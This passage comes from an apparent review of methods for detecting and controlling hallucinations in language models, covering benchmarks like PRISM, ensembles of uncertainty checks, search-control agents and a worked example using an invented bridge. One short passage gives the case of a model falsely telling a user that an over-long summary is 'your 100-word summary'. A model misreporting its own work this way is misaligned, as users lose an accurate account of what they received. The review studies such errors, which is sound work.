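With one type of probe reading the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share did not fall. The formula shows why improving accuracy can help more than lowering the correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate to 10% reduces that share to 4.2%.

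### What only outside evidence can settle

Contradictions expose some shared errors. For example, 61 cannot be both smaller and larger than 72, so two models that each accept both claims must share an error. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are wrong without being contradictory. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about which claim is true, it is impossible to tell from the models' verdicts alone how often this happens. On three question sets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions could establish only 2–11%.

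Suppose a model has stored the wrong opening year for a bridge. It answers 1913 five times, with high token probabilities, and a second model trained on similar text agrees. We would expect the same results if the bridge did open in 1913, so these checks can't distinguish the stored falsehood from a fact. A newspaper report of the opening or the builder's records could settle the question. Another web page might not, because it may repeat the mistake the models learned.

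Evidence helps only if the system uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with one that conflicted with what the models had learned. When the replacement was chosen at random, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. With the replaced references, the reasoning version of a Qwen model scored 85.2%, and the ordinary version scored 49.3%.

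The replacement references were false, and some were absurd, so overriding them is partly justified if the judge is meant to favor the truth. But a judge with a stored falsehood could override a correct reference in the same way. For a date or a number, ordinary software can compare the answer with the source, so the result doesn't depend on what a judge has stored.

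## Combining the checks in one system

A system that answers many kinds of question will run into all of these failures, and the finished answer rarely shows which one has occurred. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to separate four kinds of failure in a single benchmark. Its 9,448 items fall into four groups:

- Missing knowledge: questions about invented things, recent news, private matters or specialist subjects.
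- Wrong knowledge: questions that invite a common misconception or a mix-up between people who share a name.
- Reasoning: problems and texts that supply the facts a model needs.
- Instructions: tasks with rules about length, format or language.

The researchers tested 24 models. A model's hallucination rate in each group is 100% minus its score, and its overall rate is the average of its four group rates. On open-ended tasks, another model grades each answer from 0 to 5, so a summary that gets a 4 counts as 20% hallucination even if nothing in it is false. The table shows the four models with the lowest overall rates and the one with the highest.

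| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.5% | 8.1% | 21.6% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 54.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |

No model was best in every group, and newer models have since replaced all of these. Models that did well on wrong knowledge tended to do well on reasoning too (rank correlation about 0.68), but not necessarily on instructions (about 0.26). These correlations, calculated from the published rates, would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order in both groups and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

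PRISM assigns error types by question, so if a model fails a reasoning problem because it misread a word, the benchmark still records a reasoning error. Its "wrong knowledge" group combines falsehoods that a model has stored with facts that it holds but fails to retrieve.

Wu and colleagues then tried three common remedies on Llama 3.1 8B: more worked examples in the prompt, training to follow instructions, and training on reasoning. The table shows the hallucination rates. Prompts included one worked example unless the table lists three.

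| Group | Original model | Three examples | Instruction training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 43.2% | 43.0% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instructions | 35.3% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

No remedy meaningfully improved all four groups. Extra examples lowered every rate, but by a quarter of a point at most. Reasoning training helped with mathematics but seriously hurt performance elsewhere. The training used a single set of grade-school math solutions, and that narrowness may explain the harm. Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before answering, had the lowest rates for both reasoning and instructions.

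### Is ignoring an instruction a hallucination?

Suppose a user asks for a summary of about 100 words and a model writes an accurate one of 160. PRISM counts this as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues might too, since their faithfulness category includes departures from the user's instruction. It is not a hallucination under the definition used here, because the summary contains no false or unsupported statement. But if the model adds "Here is your 100-word summary", that does count, because it is a false statement about the model's own work.

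Excluding the instruction group changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro grows from 0.4 to 2.2 points, and Gemini 3 Flash narrowly overtakes Gemini 3 Pro. This is partly due to word counts. Gemini 3 Pro met approximate length targets 96.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 59.5%, but these rates are little evidence of whether either model makes things up.

Ignored instructions also need a different check. Ordinary software can count words, detect the language or check a file's format without estimating the model's confidence. An instruction such as "use only the attached contract" is an exception, because a model that ignores it may make claims the contract does not support. The source check has to cover that case.

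### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to combine checks is an ensemble, which merges several scores into one:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Each s is the score from one check, and each w is a weight. Developers can choose the weights by hand or fit them to past answers marked right or wrong. Joren and colleagues similarly combined a sufficiency label with the model's confidence.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports that fitted ensembles of uncertainty quantification (UQ) checks beat the best single check in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The largest gains in AUROC, 0.04 to 0.07, were for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics. Ensembles that used only the token probabilities of a single answer beat their best member in only 11 of 20 cases, probably because those scores all draw on the same numbers. Adding signals can also make an ensemble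 worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one question set, the full ensemble reached 0.822, while one without token probabilities reached 0.857.

In the DECK study, Chauhan compared the best judge alone with a weighted average of the three best scores, on questions not used in the selection.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
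| PopQA | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.75 |
| HaluEval | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable) | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.41 |

Averaging helped on ordinary trivia, made little difference on HaluEval and lowered the estimate for all three models on unanswerable questions. The margins of error are mostly between 0.03 and 0.10, so many of the changes could be due to chance. Still, the last row fits the simple explanation that averaging uninformative scores produces another uninformative score.

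Combining a probe with the model's judgment of its own answer also improves detection modestly. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), linking the two raised average accuracy at detecting Llama 3.1 8B's hallucinations from 75.4% to 77.5%.

### Routing by suspected failure

A system can instead choose its checks according to what is most likely to go wrong, because the same check can be good on one task and useless on another. *OpenHalDet* (2026) tested detectors on questions, summaries, mathematics, code and agent tasks. For Qwen3-8B, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia and 0.79 on an agent task, but 0.51 on one set of programming problems.

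*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found the same with a newer model, GPT-5.4. On one finance dataset, a token-based score reached 0.73, while the best measure of agreement in meaning reached 0.53. On a set of financial summaries, agreement did better, at 0.72 compared with 0.56 for the token score. Taking up to 20 samples per question did not reliably fix either method's weaknesses.

Routing an answer by its type of failure requires predicting the failure before any check has found one. Routing by features that software can detect is safer. The system can send calculations to a calculator, compare claims that cite a document with its text, and check reported actions against the log. Errors caused by missing facts or stored falsehoods have no such features, so the system also needs a default check for factual claims.

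Routing can also save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only where the cheap check raises an alarm. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, describes a system that turned text into equations and used simple rules to spot errors. The rules had a precision of 0.488, so slightly more than half of the alarms were false. The system still reached an accuracy of 87.7%, because an alarm only passed the problem to a stronger model for correction. A cheap check can therefore be useful despite many false alarms if the flagged cases are then checked carefully. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes a similar system in which a small model flags possible hallucinations and a larger one investigates them, and notes that a second model adds delay.

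### A controller that assesses before, during and after

Oh and Gobet's proposal, Monitor-Generate-Verify, adds a controller that assesses the task before the model starts. In the version for recalling facts, the controller keeps two running totals, one for signs that the answer is in memory and one for signs that it is not. If there is too little evidence either way, it examines the question more closely. If the first total is larger, the model tries to answer. Otherwise, the controller stops.

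After each attempt, the controller compares its confidence in the answer with a threshold. If confidence is too low, it tries again with a lower threshold:

λ = λ₀e^(−αb)

λ₀ is the starting threshold, b is the effort spent so far, and α sets how quickly the standard falls. With λ₀ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.59 by the time b reaches 3. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 would fail at the start and pass then.

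Oh and Gobet modeled this falling threshold on people, who lower their standards the longer they search. That seems backwards for factual questions, because the hardest ones take the longest search and so get the loosest standard. A safer controller would keep the threshold for answering fixed and use the effort spent only to decide when to give up.

The proposal includes no experiments and no analysis of the resources it would need. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (2025) reports a first test of a related version on 659 arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B. The preliminary results suggest that assessing difficulty first improves initial solutions and reduces the need for repeated revision, but the test did not cover factual recall. Shakarian's review finds the same imbalance across the field, with plenty of research on detecting errors and very little on using the result to control how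 a system directs its effort.

### What two checks catch together

The value of a second check depends on whether it catches different errors. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers, and one check catches 60 of them while another catches 50. If the checks are independent, the second catches half of the 40 errors that the first misses, so together they catch 80. If the second catches only errors that the first also catches, the total stays at 60.

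False alarms add up too. If the two checks independently flag 90 each of the 900 right answers, they will overlap on 9 and together flag 90 + 90 − 9 = 171 right answers.

| Rule | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Second check only | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Either check, independent | 80 | 171 | 32% |
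| Either check, second catches nothing new | 60 | 171 | 26% |
| Both checks must flag, independent | 30 | 9 | 77% |

Flagging an answer when either check fails suits a system that responds to a flag with a quick search. If the system withholds flagged answers instead, requiring both checks to fail is a better fit because it withholds few correct answers.

Real checks fall between full independence and complete overlap. In one of Chauhan's examples, Llama-3-8B answered 500 trivia questions and got 205 wrong. A consistency check flagged 142 of the errors and P(True) flagged 147. Both checks caught 119 of the same errors and only one caught another 51, for a total of 170. Independent checks with the same detection rates would have caught about 187, and completely overlapping ones 147.

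In the published counts, P(True) alone flagged 64 of the 295 right answers, and the two checks together flagged 93. Adding the consistency check therefore caught 23 more errors, but it also flagged 29 more right answers and required five extra answers to every question. Whether it is worth adding depends on what happens to a flagged answer.

### Letting uncertainty decide when to search

*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) tests self-assessment as a control for search more directly, by training a search agent using an estimate of how reliable its conclusion would be without further evidence. The trained agent searched more often as its uncertainty rose. It searched less than HiPRAG, another search agent, when uncertainty was low, and both searched frequently when it was high. Its searches also raised estimated reliability by more than HiPRAG's did. A working control should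 behave this way, but fewer searches are an improvement only if the answers stay as accurate.

*SAAS* (2026), a related approach, tracks during training which questions the agent can currently answer from memory, and penalizes a search only when memory or the evidence already collected is enough. The searches it penalizes therefore change as the agent learns, much as Fu and colleagues' training targets for self-judgment do.

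How much searching is too much depends on the use. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as resource use out of proportion to the gain in correct answers. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 tokens on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right, which is 1,250 tokens per right answer. With a second search, it uses 1,500 tokens per question and gets 84 right, or about 1,790 tokens per right answer. A casual chatbot should probably skip the second search. For medical questions, four more right answers in 100 could easily justify it. The paper concludes that no universal threshold is practical.

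A failed search is also evidence that there is nothing to find. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that looks through records for a missing detail and can ask a person instead. If p is the chance that the detail is in the records and a is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q = pa(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − a)ᵏ)

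With p = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the first search has a 40% chance of success. The chance falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two, and 10% after four. The system should stop when the expected benefit of another search no longer justifies the resources it would use. A system could use the same reasoning to decide when to stop trying to retrieve a fact from memory, although repeated attempts by one model are less independent than the formula assumes. The result is theoretical, and applying it requires estimates of p and a that a real system may not have.

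### One question through the whole sequence

A user asks, "How old was the Kestrel Bridge when it closed in 2019?" This invented bridge from the previous section opened in May 1931 and closed in October 2019, so the right answer is 88 years. The model dates the opening to 1913.

The table follows the question through seven steps. The thresholds are also invented, and a real system would set them using questions with known answers. None of the studies described so far tested the whole sequence.

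| Step | Signal | Threshold | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A council notice confirms the bridge and its closure in October 2019 | One reliable record | Continue; without a record, question the premise | One search |
| Memory | The model's estimate that it knows the opening year is 0.9 | 0.8 | Accept "1913" as a candidate | Two short model calls |
| Retrieval | Five sampled answers all give 1913, so their semantic entropy is 0 | Above 0.5 | No further attempts | Five short answers |
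| Source | The builder's report gives May 1931 | The year must match exactly | Reject 1913 and look for a second record | Two searches |
| Reasoning | A date calculator gives 88 full years | Exact match | Replace any other result | Almost nothing |
| Actions | The log shows that the system opened all three records | One log entry for each claimed action | Remove any claim without an entry | Almost nothing |
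| Wording | Two separate records support the opening date | Two records | State it plainly; with one record, name it and hedge | A few words |

The wrong year, 1913, passes both the memory and retrieval steps. If the system stopped there, it would subtract 1913 from 2019 and tell the user, with no warning, that the bridge was 106 years old. A calculator would not catch the error, because the subtraction is correct. Only the source step catches it, because the system requires a record for every date, however confident the model is.

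The memory check should run in a separate context so that text from the premise search can't inflate the model's confidence. The reasoning check comes after the source check so that the system doesn't calculate with a date the source check would reject. The calculator also needs the months, since a bridge that opened in May 1931 and closed in March 2019 would have been 87 years old when it closed, not 88.

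If the model's estimate for the opening year had been 0.3, or the five answers had named five different years, the system could have let the model reason for longer and used the candidates as search terms. If no record existed, it could have given its best candidate with a hedge or declined to answer.

False alarms add up over the seven steps. If each step independently has a 2% chance of flagging a right answer, 13% of right answers will be flagged at least once. For most casual questions, a system should skip several steps.

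### When the checks disagree

In the bridge example, three of the four signals support the wrong year. Suppose the consistency score is 1.0, the token score is 0.9, the score from a judge that makes the same error is 0.9, and the score for matching the builder's report is 0. The average is 0.7, so the wrong year would pass a threshold of 0.6. Averaging gives the mismatch only a quarter of the weight, even though the other three scores may all result from the same mistake in the training data.

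It makes sense to decide in advance what each check can overrule. A calculator should overrule the model's arithmetic, and the log should overrule the model's account of what it did, because both are much more reliable than the model. A judge may be wrong, so its doubt should trigger a search but not replace the answer.

Documents are harder because they can be wrong too. Yona and colleagues argue that an agent should weigh retrieved text against its own beliefs instead of accepting whatever appears in its context. That protects against a bad page, but in the bridge example the model's belief is wrong. The model's confidence can't show whether the document or the belief is at fault. So when a document contradicts a belief the model is confident in, the system should look for a second record with a different origin. If it can't find one, it should tell the user about the conflict.

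### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Fu and colleagues found that learning new facts can make a model's self-judgment worse, and other scores can shift too. In Chauhan's trivia example, the best threshold for P(True) was 0.996, so the system would treat a score of 0.99 as doubtful. A small shift in the model's probabilities could move most answers across that threshold. For a similar reason, *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* converts uncertainty to reliability separately for each model.

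The best check can differ between models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two small models. For Llama 3.2 3B, a simple comparison of the wording of repeated answers did best, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.69 for semantic entropy. For Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy did best, with 0.89 against 0.87 for the simple comparison. These rankings are very uncertain because the models got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right, but they are a reason to test again after changing models.

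The rule for choosing a threshold matters too. Chauhan mostly used a rule that balances errors caught against correct answers wrongly flagged. A common alternative, which maximizes the F1 score, flagged every answer on the two question sets where most answers were wrong.

A better model can also make an unchanged check less useful. Suppose a check catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of right answers. When 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 40% of its flags are real errors. If a model update halves the errors, the check catches 30 and flags 95 right answers, so only 24% of its flags are real errors. Reviewers may then start ignoring the flags.

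Developers can catch most of this by keeping a standard set of test questions, some with known answers and some unanswerable, and running every check on it after each change to the model, the prompt or the search tool. They should keep these questions out of training and replace some of them regularly, since a model may learn the answers from public copies.

### Why not look everything up?

Yona and colleagues argue that a system still needs to estimate what it knows, even if it can search for any fact and run any calculation. In their view, tools solve a storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact, but create a control problem. The system still has to decide when to search, when it has enough evidence and what to do when the evidence conflicts with the model's memory.

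Where searches take few resources and errors do serious harm, a fixed rule to look up every date is better than searching only when the model's confidence is low. The fixed rule would have handled the bridge question correctly without any self-assessment, while the confidence-based system would have kept the wrong year. Yona and colleagues suggest that tests should penalize an agent for looking up a fact it could have given correctly without searching, even if its answer is right. That is reasonable for a chatbot that has to respond quickly, but it would discourage the exhaustive checking that people expect in legal research.

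Their reply is stronger on what happens after the search. Retrieved documents can be incomplete, and even the best system in the HalluHard tests hallucinated with web search. A system that searches more often therefore still has to judge whether the evidence answers the question.

Sometimes a model can't look up the answer. A user may ask for a forecast, an interpretation of an ambiguous sentence, or a diagnosis of an undocumented fault, or the search tool may fail. In these cases, the model's own uncertainty is the main guide to whether it should answer and how firmly.
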